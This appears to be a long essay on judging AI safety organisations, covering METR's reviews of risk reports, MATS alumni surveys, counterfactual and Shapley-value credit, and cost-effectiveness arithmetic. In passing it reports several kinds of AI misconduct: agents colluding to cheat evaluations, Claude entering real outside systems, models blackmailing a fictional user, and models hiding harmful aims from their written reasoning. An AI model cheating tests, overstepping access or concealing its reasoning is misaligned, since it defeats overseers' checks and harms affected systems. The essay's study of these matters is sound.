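The new training does fit one of their findings, that the agents who first looked for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks. But OpenAI's staff could read the same records, and the company had also asked CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check its findings and suggest changes. A message showing that an OpenAI manager changed the training because of something only the outsiders had noticed would be a smoking gun, but no such message is public.

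METR and Redwood took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Their criticisms of OpenAI are therefore stronger evidence than their praise.

METR's influence is easier to trace in Anthropic's risk reports, which argue that the company's models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released an early one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with a review by METR. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* quotes the report's admission that Anthropic's staff had misunderstood one another about whether training might lead a model to leave harmful aims out of its written reasoning. The confusion became clear only when METR asked about it, and the company said that working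 with METR had sped up some changes in its practices. Companies rarely volunteer such an embarrassing story unless it is true, so it is strong evidence that METR noticed something insiders had missed. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, since "some changes" could be minor.

In May, METR (2026) found that one section of Anthropic's February report didn't support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, and it wrote a second review to cover the corrections it expected the company to make. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues, who had only the internal report to work from, agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to be very dangerous. They thought Anthropic's report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's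 Risk Report* (2026), for which another METR team had extensive private data, also concluded that catastrophic risk had been low, but that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR is therefore willing to disagree with a developer in public, but nobody has yet shown that any of these reviews led to a model being delayed or retrained.

One of the clearest traces of an outside organisation's influence came about by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test records in July and disclosed three cases in which Claude had got into real outside systems. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, its staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.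 It might have discovered the gap eventually, but it did so in August because it was preparing for an outside review, before METR had tested anything.

The report that attracted the most attention is weaker evidence of influence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's data and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tests about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this the most influential new evidence behind a recent wave of alarm. However, Anthropic redacted the most important data, and a co-author received a job offer from the company during the project, which they declined. The report also cannot explain Amodei's call for a slowdown, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development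 amid slowdown calls* dates to 12 September, almost eight weeks before METR published.

The last step in the chain is still a matter of judgement. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but gives her own views, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to take control from humans. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She also mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after this year's incidents, which are the obvious explanation for the slowdown.

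| Step | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers give METR access | Four took part in early 2026, and Anthropic now gives staff-level access | Well supported |
| METR notices what insiders missed | The misunderstanding about training | Supported, by few cases |
| Developers change what they publish | Safety policies and corrected risk reports | Well supported at Anthropic, less so elsewhere |
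| Developers change how they work | Faster changes in 2025, a wider search in 2026 | Supported for small changes |
| Developers delay or retrain a major model | None traced to METR | Untested |
| Catastrophe becomes less likely | No accepted measure | Untested |

A new evaluator might not get the same access as METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Developers also choose their own reviewers, so a newcomer may not get even that much access.

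### MATS and its alumni

An evaluator can trace individually the few large decisions that METR hopes to change, but needs statistics and a comparison group to assess MATS, which hopes to change hundreds of careers.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a 2024 survey of people from MATS's first four programmes, of whom 72 (46%) replied. Just over half of the respondents had applied for a job since the programme and got past the first round of interviews, and 8% said MATS had made a publication of theirs much better. A survey in the third quarter of 2025 got 123 replies, probably from fewer than a third of MATS's alumni by then. MATS warns that alumni who were successful or still engaged with the programme were more likely to answer. Neither survey had a comparison group of similar people who didn't attend.

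If 46% of alumni reply and 80% of those work in AI safety, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 37% to 91%, depending on what the non-respondents do. The real figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, and MATS could narrow the range by looking up the non-respondents' jobs online. But late respondents can differ from early ones. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni as working on AI capabilities (making models more powerful), and two of them first answered in September 2024, too late for the published statistics. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but they would have been noticeable in a sample of 72.

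Selection is a bigger problem than missing answers. MATS takes about one applicant in 23 and looks for people likely to do well in AI safety, so many of its fellows would probably have found work in the field even if the programme had taught them nothing. Alumni can't say how much difference the programme made, because they don't know how their careers would have gone without it. They may also overstate its effect because they are grateful to MATS or want to believe the fellowship was worth doing.

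Self-reports are still worth collecting. They can show whether alumni hold relevant jobs, which anyone can check. If few do, MATS would have failed a hoop test. Alumni can also say which part of the programme helped, such as a mentor, a desk or an introduction. If nearly all of them name the mentor, MATS could try spending less on the rest.

Some claims by individuals are specific enough for process tracing. One respondent told MATS that Apollo Research wouldn't have existed without it. An evaluator could ask when Apollo's founders met, whether they already had a plan before the programme, and how their first funder heard about them. If the founders had registered the organisation and raised money beforehand, the claim would fail.

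MATS may now be able to measure its effect on careers in general more reliably. In summer 2026 it reviewed applications centrally for the first time, instead of having each research stream review its own. If the central review scored everyone on the same scale, MATS could compare the careers of applicants just above and just below the cut-off three years later. The two groups should have been nearly alike when they applied, so a large difference would probably be due to the programme. This comparison wouldn't measure the effect on the strongest applicants, who might have needed the programme least.

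### How similar efforts have fared

When a new organisation has no track record, an evaluator can start from how similar organisations usually fare. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about half of new American businesses close within five years and roughly two-thirds within ten. Most are small firms that close when customers stop paying. A nonprofit can survive for as long as donors fund it, whether or not it achieves anything, so survival is weaker evidence of success for a nonprofit than for a business.

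Charities from an incubator are a closer match. Ambitious Impact, which starts charities mainly in global health and animal welfare, has estimated that about two in five of them do as well as the best in their fields, two in five keep going with less impact than it hoped, and one in five close within a few years. But the incubator is judging its own charities, and it starts from ideas with evidence behind them, such as a health programme that has already worked in another country. AI safety founders seldom have comparable evidence. One in five therefore seems a more reasonable first guess than two in five for the chance that a new AI safety organisation achieves its main goal. The judge can then raise that figure for a specific reason, such as a signed access agreement with a developer.

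The best-known parallel for research and advocacy comes from nuclear weapons. In late 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, Congress approved up to $400m to help secure and dismantle its weapons. The Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, had funded research at Harvard on what might happen to them, and its president helped to bring the researchers together with the two senators behind the bill, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8, only weeks after a larger aid proposal had collapsed. This sequence suggests that the research may have helped. A sceptic could reply that Nunn was already trying to get such a law, and that an attempted coup in Moscow that August had frightened people more than any briefing could. The research probably did more to shape the plan and win over colleagues than to make people want to act.

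People retell that story because it ended well. The MacArthur Foundation made a large commitment to reducing nuclear risk in 2015, then announced in 2021 that it would leave the field after an outside evaluation found no clear route to its main goal. Mass campaigns are harder to judge. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons. The freeze never became American policy, but five years later Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. Some historians think the movement pushed Reagan towards negotiation, while others credit Gorbachev or Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons.

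The history of biological weapons shows why evaluators need to check whether promises are kept. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, pressed American officials to give up these weapons, and President Nixon renounced them in November 1969. An international ban followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. An evaluator who had only counted signatures would have judged the ban a success. AI developers may also fail to follow their published safety policies, which is a reason to value investigators who can check what companies do after publishing them.

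### A checklist of weak evidence

Each of the following has some value as evidence in a proposal, but could easily be present even if the organisation had changed nothing.

- Citations. Researchers cite work out of habit or to criticise it, and the people who cite a paper are rarely the people who decide how to train a model.
- Media mentions. Journalists prefer striking stories. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional user. It made headlines and came up in Congress, but most of the coverage didn't stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly.
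- Meetings with officials. Staff in a legislature meet many groups, and a polite hearing costs them half an hour.
- Endorsements by grantees or alumni. They may want another grant or a reference, and those who were disappointed are less likely to be asked for a quote.
- A funder's own praise. The funder chose the organisation and looks wise if it succeeds. A review of past grants is more convincing when somebody else carries it out.
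- Thanks from a developer. Thanks are free and make the company look open. An admission that an outsider found its mistake is much better evidence.
- A company's published promise. The company may later weaken it, as Anthropic did.
- Money raised. It shows that funders were persuaded, and some of them may have relied on one another's judgement.
- A change that came soon after the organisation's work. Other people were usually pushing for the same change, and sometimes, as at OpenAI in August, it had already begun.

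## Subtracting what would have happened anyway and the harm it could do

Even if an organisation changes a decision, somebody else might have changed it a few months later. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the organisation and what would have happened without it. The figure of 90 microdooms for the invented incident body is the difference between a world in which it investigates and one in which nobody does. But METR, or the federal board proposed in Congress, might do some of that work anyway. The figure also leaves out any harm the body might cause.

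### What would happen without it

The founders put the chance that another group would do the same work at 40%, which reduces 90 microdooms to 54. Founders can easily set this chance too low, because they know their own plans better than other people's. Snodin led a team at the think tank Rethink Priorities that spent eight months of 2023 trying to start projects to reduce existential risk from AI. The team listed about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, sought founders for four and expected to launch one. At least once, the team investigated an area fairly thoroughly and thought it had found a gap, but later found that the area was crowded.

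Another group's work replaces the body's only if it comes in time. The founders plan for a developer to adopt the remedy by June 2028. If METR would have found the same cause in 2029, after the developer had trained its dangerous model, the body should keep full credit. If the other group's work would have come later but still helped, the body gets credit for the time it saved. For example, if a remedy would be useful for two years and another group would have supplied it six months later, the body provided a quarter of the benefit.

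The 40% chance of replacement also has to hold in the cases where the body succeeds. A developer willing to open its files to a newcomer would probably open them to METR too, so the body is most likely to succeed where others could have done the work. If the chance of replacement in those cases is 60%, the body is worth 36 microdooms rather than 54.

A donor's impact also depends on whether someone else would have paid. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives an example involving AMF, a charity that supplies bed nets against malaria. AMF spends $1m on a distribution. If it hadn't, Britain's aid department would have spent $500,000 on the same nets, but the department instead spends that money on something half as valuable. AMF's counterfactual impact is therefore worth $750,000: its own $1m, minus the $500,000 it displaced, plus the $250,000 worth of good the department did elsewhere.

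Displaced money can still be spent elsewhere, but it may sit unspent for a while if the other funder is short of grantmakers. A donor may therefore achieve little by paying for something Coefficient was about to fund, but could make a large difference by funding a good proposal stuck in its queue. A grant can also attract money from other funders. In another of Sempere's examples, AMF's $1m brings in $400,000 from the Gates Foundation that would have done half as much good elsewhere, so AMF's impact rises to $1.2m. The incident body's figures leave out these effects because they change how much difference a particular donor makes, not what the body achieves.

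Founders and staff would have done something else with their time. Suppose five of the body's investigators would otherwise have done safety work worth two microdooms each. Subtracting those 10 microdooms leaves 44. The loss would be smaller if their old employers could easily replace them. Sempere imagines a job worth 100 with several equally good applicants who have nothing else to do. Any one of them has a counterfactual impact of zero, because the employer could hire another. But few people can reconstruct from logs what 1,200 AI agents did, so METR or Redwood would struggle to replace an investigator who left. Recruiting air accident investigators and teaching them about AI would take longer but displace much less safety work.

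### Sharing the credit

Most successes need more than one organisation. The incident body can't find a cause without a developer's records, and the developer might not hand them over without pressure from campaigners. If two organisations are both necessary for a result worth 100, each has a counterfactual impact of 100, because removing either one reduces the result to zero. A funder who added up the two impacts would count 200.

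The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the result so that the shares add up to 100. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time, notes how much the result rises when each one joins, and averages this over every possible order:

*Shapley value of A = average over all orders of (result just after A joins − result just before A joins)*

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
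|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 100 |
| B, then A | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

The Shapley value also works when either contributor would have been enough. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, the same as if nobody had invented it. The Shapley value gives each half the credit. It is the only rule that makes the shares add up to the total, treats equal contributors equally, gives nothing to anyone who never makes a difference, and gives each contributor the same total whether a project's parts are assessed separately or together.

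Sempere thinks donors should use Shapley values, because donors who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can get a worse result together. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. One large project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, and two small ones cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. A donor who expects the other to back the large project would add 15 units by joining in and 10 by funding a small one. If both reason this way, they produce 15 units when they could have produced 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the large project and 10 for a small one, so Shapley values favour the small projects.

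*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues that subtracting what would have happened anyway also makes funders bad partners. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, has tried to estimate whether its grants would lead the Global Fund, a large funder of malaria programmes, to spend less. A funder that counts only what others wouldn't have paid for has a reason to let them pay first, even though all of them want to prevent the same malaria cases.

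### Which figure a funder should use

The main reply is that choosing between actions requires comparing what would happen under each. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a hundred trapped miners who can be saved if four people stand on a platform. Four people are ready to do this, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people alone. The miners will survive whether or not the fifth joins, so if the fifth does join, ten people would die who could have been saved. Yet an equal share of the credit for the rescue would be 20 lives, which makes joining look better than saving ten.

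Shapley values can also mislead people who are still deciding what to do. In the discussion below *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism*, commenters considered three teams that could each try to make a vaccine. Each attempt costs 2 and has an independent 50% chance of success, and having at least one vaccine is worth 8. The expected net gain is 2 with either one or two teams, but only 1 with three. If all three try, each team's Shapley value, after costs, is one third. This is above zero, so all three would go ahead if they compared it only with doing nothing. But a third team would raise the chance of getting a vaccine only from 75% to 87.5%, which is worth 1 and costs 2, so a team that considered what it would add to the other two would stay out.

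The philosopher Toby Ord suggested, as a compromise, that Shapley values are suitable only while the other parties' decisions are still "live". The post accepts this but argues that the decisions usually are live, because large funders watch one another and decide again every year. That is a good reason for funders to talk to each other. If the three teams, or the two donors, share a goal, they can agree who does what without a formula.

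Another weakness of Shapley values as a guide to grants is that they depend on how the contributors are grouped. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated at government clinics. For the same clinics and reminders, the charity's share is 250,000 people if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

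A funder deciding whether to make a grant should therefore use the grant's counterfactual impact, allowing for how other funders are likely to react. Shapley values are better for dividing credit afterwards, or for negotiating who should pay for a joint project. They also show why a funder shouldn't add up grantees' claims. If a funder supported both the incident body and a campaign without which no developer would cooperate, each grantee could truthfully claim the same 54 microdooms, but the two together would be worth only 54.

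### How an organisation can make things worse

The incident body could also do harm by giving false reassurance. It might blame the wrong cause, and executives and regulators might relax once the developer had fixed it, while the real problem remained. The founders estimate that the body adds a 5% chance of this happening, and that if it did happen, the risk of catastrophe would rise by 200 microdooms. The expected harm is therefore 10 microdooms, which brings the total down to 34.

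An audit can give false reassurance even if nobody makes a mistake. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of developers' risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with Californian law and keeps another for its own use. A company could likewise invite outsiders to investigate one narrow question, then quote their answer as though it covered everything. Investigators can make this harder by stating prominently what they were not allowed to see.

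Safety work can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models better behaved and much easier to sell. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) notes that people often debate whether developing it was really safety research, but Anthropic thinks it was, because later safety methods built on it. The incident body could also speed up development, though to a lesser extent, because an agent that no longer breaks out of its test environment is a more attractive product. If bringing dangerous systems forward by a month added 100 microdooms of risk, about ten days of acceleration would cancel the body's 34-microdoom reduction.

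A new group can crowd out better ones by taking their money, staff or access. Hoffman predicted in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) that OpenAI would divert attention and resources from groups working directly on the alignment of superintelligence and eventually make it harder for them to raise money. Funding for AI safety has grown enormously since then, though some of those groups might have received more without OpenAI. For the incident body, access is the greater worry, because a developer that disliked METR's questions could invite the new body instead and still say it had allowed an independent inquiry.

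### When the most optimistic founder decides

The risk of harm also grows with the number of groups that could start a project without anyone's permission. Suppose five groups independently consider a harmful project, and each has a one-in-four chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 76%, and with ten groups it is 94%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic group is the one that acts, and it is also the most likely to have overestimated the project.

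The curse matters in AI safety because some projects do harm that is hard to undo. A group that publishes a dangerous capability can't withdraw it, and a clumsy campaign can make a legislator less willing to listen to other groups. Snodin thought his team needed founders strongly motivated to reduce extreme risks, partly because AI projects have an unusually high potential for harm, and this requirement narrowed the choice of founders. But strong motivation doesn't protect a founder from the curse, and it may make it harder to accept that a project is a bad idea.

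Founders can reduce the danger by finding out who has already considered the idea and why they dropped it. If four groups rejected a project because they thought it would help attackers, a fifth has strong evidence that it is harmful, unless the four all relied on the same adviser. Rejections for lack of funding are little evidence of harm. Giving every group a veto would be an overreaction. If each of the five independently judged correctly three times in four, all five would approve a good project only 24% of the time. A majority vote would approve about 90% of good projects and 10% of harmful ones.

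### OpenAI and Anthropic

Starting a company to build powerful AI more safely is the hardest case to judge, because the company could plausibly both make AI safer and make it arrive sooner. Philanthropists have backed this theory of change twice.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30m over three years for OpenAI, then a small nonprofit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the main benefit would come from partnership rather than money. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only worked on safety, and that someone inside could encourage alignment research and help prepare for policy problems.

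Open Philanthropy published the questions it would ask before renewing its grant to OpenAI, including whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk. It did not discuss whether the partnership might speed up AI development. It disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and that Amodei and another OpenAI researcher lived in Karnofsky's house and advised Open Philanthropy. These ties make the funder's confidence in OpenAI's leaders weaker evidence, though they don't make the decision wrong.

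The money itself probably did little to speed up OpenAI, since Microsoft invested $1bn two years later. The partnership may have mattered more as an endorsement of OpenAI as a good place to work for people worried about AI. Critics think the people it attracted helped OpenAI build stronger models sooner, while defenders reply that they made OpenAI take alignment more seriously. The board seat also gave less power than it seemed to. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within five days and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

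Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, invested in its first funding round, which raised $124m. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, later moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that they did so partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest. By late 2025 the stake was worth an estimated $500m.

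Anthropic's original argument was that safety researchers needed the most capable models. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If future models turned out to be very dangerous, convincing people of the danger would also take evidence from large models. *Core views* acknowledged that such research could hasten the release of dangerous technology, but argued that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying outdated systems. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and at first chose to study it instead of releasing it.

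Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds a second argument, the "Race to the Top". He argues that rivals can copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes and must match its practices to compete for staff. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always become more interested in that practice. He claims a company run this way could make overall risk lower than if it didn't exist. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the field.

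Critics think the acceleration is the larger effect. While at OpenAI, some of Anthropic's founders worked out how predictably models improve with more computing power, then led the training of GPT-3, which showed rivals how capable a larger model could be. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and argues that the industry shouldn't be left to police itself. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic pushes rivals to compete on safety, but says it also pushes them to race towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

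There is some evidence that safer firms set norms. After Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, OpenAI made a similar commitment, although Mowshowitz says neither has delivered it in full. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slowdown. But Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic caused them, because regulators were pressing all the companies at once. OpenAI's promise of access may also have had another cause, because both companies made their promises after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies.

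Invented numbers can illustrate what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% if Anthropic is the first to build a sufficiently powerful system and 30% if a rival is, so that without Anthropic the risk is 30%. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, its existence reduces the risk to 25%, as long as nothing else changes. But if the extra competition speeds everyone up and this adds more than five percentage points to the risk, Anthropic has made the world more dangerous. If Anthropic's example also lowers the risk when a rival is first by six points, to 24%, the acceleration would have to add more than nine points to outweigh the benefits. No one has measured either effect, and reasonable people could estimate that the acceleration adds two points or fifteen.

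Founders of AI companies often answer that somebody else would have built the technology anyway. In an example from Sempere, ten people each release a copy of a harmful AI model, and the first release does all the damage, worth 10 million. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have caused it without them. Each person's counterfactual impact is therefore zero, while the Shapley value assigns a million of the damage to each. If the others can't be persuaded to hold back, one person's refusal changes nothing. But in 2015 or 2021, hardly anyone had committed the huge sums the race now involves, so founders and their backers had more reason to ask what would happen if they all held back.

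The argument is weaker for a founder who wants to start another safety-minded developer in late 2026. Anthropic already gives rivals an example to copy, so a second one would add less. Amodei says the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. A newcomer could therefore study models just behind the frontier and publish its methods. It would give up some influence but add much less to the AI race.

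### Backlash against safety money

Large, visible spending on AI safety can provoke opponents who then obstruct everyone in the field. This became a practical concern in 2026. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on the effective altruism movement for promoting AI "doom". *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that a White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families", and that presidential adviser David Sacks called groups tied to the movement part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

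Secrecy about donors makes such attacks easier. A new protest group called Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week to coordinate student walkouts at more than 100 colleges, but its website didn't say who was paying. A hostile Protos article, *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, emphasised that the donors were unnamed and that a strategist also worked for the Center for AI Safety. It quoted a sceptic who called the campaign astroturfing, meaning a fake grassroots movement.

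Even technical work can be attacked as advocacy. In October The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, portrayed the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face breach as one step in a premeditated campaign for a slowdown. Its evidence was largely that the investigators, campaigners and donors had shared employers, funders and friends. People in a small field would have such ties, and would all react to the same breach, even if they had planned nothing together. But an official who distrusts the movement may believe the story, and the incident body would need that official to believe its reports.

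Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying the criticism because they don't want regulation, though he agrees that well-funded safety groups deserve scrutiny too. If he is right, opponents would attack the field however modestly it behaved, and one more organisation would add little to the backlash. Hostility to effective altruists also hasn't stopped the government from adopting some of their ideas. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluators.

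The risk seems to depend on how people spend the money as well as how much. Leicht observes that heavy political spending by the AI industry has already made some candidates avoid talking about AI. To keep safety spending from having the same effect, he recommends building a wider range of groups that could work with politicians of both parties. A new organisation could therefore reduce the backlash if it has its own political contacts, but would probably add to it if it is just the same donors and staff under a new name.

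The incident body could suffer from a backlash it did nothing to cause. If that backlash stopped regulators from imposing its remedy, the gross figure would fall from 90 microdooms to 60, and the net figure from 34 to 16.

### What would turn the sign

The body's net effect is the gross figure after the correction for replacement, minus the two costs:

*90 × 0.6 − 10 − (0.05 × 200) = 34 microdooms*

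The table shows how far each estimate would have to move, with the others unchanged, for the body to do no good at all.

| Estimate | Founders' figure | Net effect is zero at |
|---|---|---|
| Gross effect | 90 microdooms | 33 microdooms |
| Chance that another group would do the work | 40% | 78% |
| Cost of displaced work | 10 microdooms | 44 microdooms |
| Added chance of false reassurance | 5% | 22% |
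| Harm if false reassurance occurs | 200 microdooms | 880 microdooms |

Most of these margins look comfortable, but the last one is doubtful. The founders assume that a successful remedy would lower the risk by 1,000 microdooms and that a misleading report would raise it by only 200. They could argue that developers have other safeguards and would notice some mistakes. A sceptic might think that a wrong report does as much harm as a right one does good. In that case, false reassurance adds 50 microdooms of expected risk, and the net effect is to raise risk by 6.

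Several smaller changes could also combine to cancel the benefit. If the chance of replacement is 60%, displaced work subtracts 15 microdooms, and the chance of false reassurance is 10%, the body is worth about one microdoom. The calculation leaves out acceleration and any backlash the body causes. A 1% chance of provoking a backlash that added 3,400 microdooms, or 0.34 percentage points, would cancel the entire benefit of 34 microdooms.

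The founders can change some of these numbers before they ask for money. They could refuse any investigation whose terms barred them from disclosing what they had not been allowed to see, and have an outside expert challenge each finding before release. If those rules cut the chance of false reassurance from 5% to 2% without making developers less willing to cooperate, the net effect would rise from 34 to 40. But if the rules also lowered the chance of access from 0.5 to about 0.44, the gain would disappear. The founders should ask developers about these terms when they ask for access.

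## Putting a number on expected impact

Whether 34 microdooms is a good return on $10m depends on what else the money could buy. Funders who want to compare their options numerically make back-of-the-envelope calculations, which multiply a few guessed quantities to roughly estimate impact per dollar. They then have to convert the estimates to the same unit, judge how wrong each might be, and decide how much impact per dollar they require before funding something.

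### Units of risk reduction

The incident body's 34 microdooms for $10m come to 3.4 microdooms per million dollars. Many people use basis points instead. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or 100 microdooms, so the body's risk reduction is 34 basis points per billion dollars. Some funders use the inverse, the cost per basis point, which here is about $29m.

Another unit requires an assumption about how likely catastrophe is. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman (2026) says he quantifies whenever possible when comparing donations. On his scale, the expected value of the future as it stands is 100, and the value if the Sun exploded today is 0. Going from 100 to 101 is a "1% future-improvement", and his unit of cost-effectiveness is one such improvement per $5bn. The $5bn is arbitrary; he chose it so that many decent opportunities would score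 between 1 and 20.

To convert the body's figure, suppose the chance of existential catastrophe is 40% and a catastrophe would leave nothing of value. Removing one percentage point of risk raises the chance of a good future from 60% to 61%, which makes the future 1.67% more valuable. The body removes 0.0034 points, and $5bn is 500 times its budget:

*0.0034% ÷ 0.6 × 500 ≈ 2.8%*

The body therefore scores about 2.8. If the chance of catastrophe were 80%, the same 34 microdooms would score 8.5, and at 10% they would score 1.9. Two assessors who agree about everything the body will do can therefore give it very different scores if one thinks a catastrophe is more likely. The advantage of this unit is that it can also measure work that would make the future better without preventing a catastrophe.

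| Unit | The incident body |
|---|---|
| Microdooms per $1m | 3.4 |
| Basis points per $1bn | 34 |
| Dollars per basis point | About $29m |
| 1% future-improvements per $5bn | About 2.8, if the chance of catastrophe is 40% |

Mistakes in converting units can be larger than any real difference between organisations. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, cites a Rethink Priorities model in which $8bn to $20bn reduces existential risk by 0.6%, and converts this to $1.6m to $4m per basis point. But if the 0.6% means 0.6 percentage points, or 60 basis points, each basis point costs $133m to $333m, about 80 times as much. The incident body looks far worse than this benchmark under the first conversion and far better under the second.

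### Two published estimates

One of Stein-Perlman's illustrations covers the whole AI safety nonprofit sector, which he takes to cost $1bn a year. He supposes that a year of its work lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 0.8 percentage points and makes futures without a takeover 0.6% better. With a 40% chance of takeover, the first effect is worth 1.33%, so the total is about 2%. He then supposes that 1% more money, or $10m, would increase the sector's value by only 0.1%:

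*2% × 0.1% = 0.002% per $10m, or 1% per $5bn*

The sector therefore scores 1 at the margin. The arithmetic is right, but the score depends heavily on the 0.1%. If an extra dollar did as much good as the dollars already in the sector, 1% more money would add 1% to its value and the score would be 10. A lower figure is sensible because the best people and projects tend to get funded first, but that isn't enough to decide between 0.1% and 0.5%. Some of the inputs are also placeholders, so the score isn't reliable enough to quote as a finding.

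A forecaster's estimate for GovAI from 2022 has a different problem. It starts with a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind is then the builder. GovAI's work is supposed to raise the chance that things go well from 50% to 55%:

*0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 0.16 percentage points*

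The published answer was 0.081 points, exactly half of what the stated inputs give. The forecaster seems to have also multiplied by the initial 50%. That would be correct if GovAI raised the chance of success by 5% of its starting value, to 52.5%, but the stated increase was five percentage points. A reader who saw only the final answer could not have noticed the error.

The five-point shift was also the least certain input. The forecaster based it mostly on the fact that Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, now had a senior strategy role at DeepMind, and admitted that a better figure could be below 0.5 points or above 5. At 0.5 points, the answer would fall to 0.016. One reviewer thought the estimate was too optimistic and objected that it left out the training of new researchers and policy staff, which he thought was GovAI's main route to impact.

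The forecaster then replaced the single guesses with ranges and reported a new average of 0.52 points. Multiplying the ranges as printed gives an average of only about 0.06 points and a median of about 0.01. The average is higher than the median because a few very favourable combinations pull it up. Ranges show uncertainty better than single guesses do, but they make the arithmetic harder to check.

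### How errors multiply

Suppose a calculation multiplies four independent guesses. For each, the assessor thinks there is an even chance that the truth lies within a factor of 1.3 of the guess in either direction. Some guesses will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. If being out by a given factor is equally likely in either direction, and the errors follow the usual bell curve on a ratio scale, then:

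*uncertainty of the product = (uncertainty of each guess)^√(number of guesses)*

With four guesses, the uncertainty is a factor of 1.3 squared, or 1.7. Comparing two organisations involves two such products, so the uncertainty grows to 1.7^√2, or 2.1. An organisation that looks 2.1 times as good as another therefore has a 75% chance of being better. The table shows how quickly the necessary lead grows.

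| Each guess uncertain by a factor of | Product of four guesses | Lead needed to be 75% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 22 |

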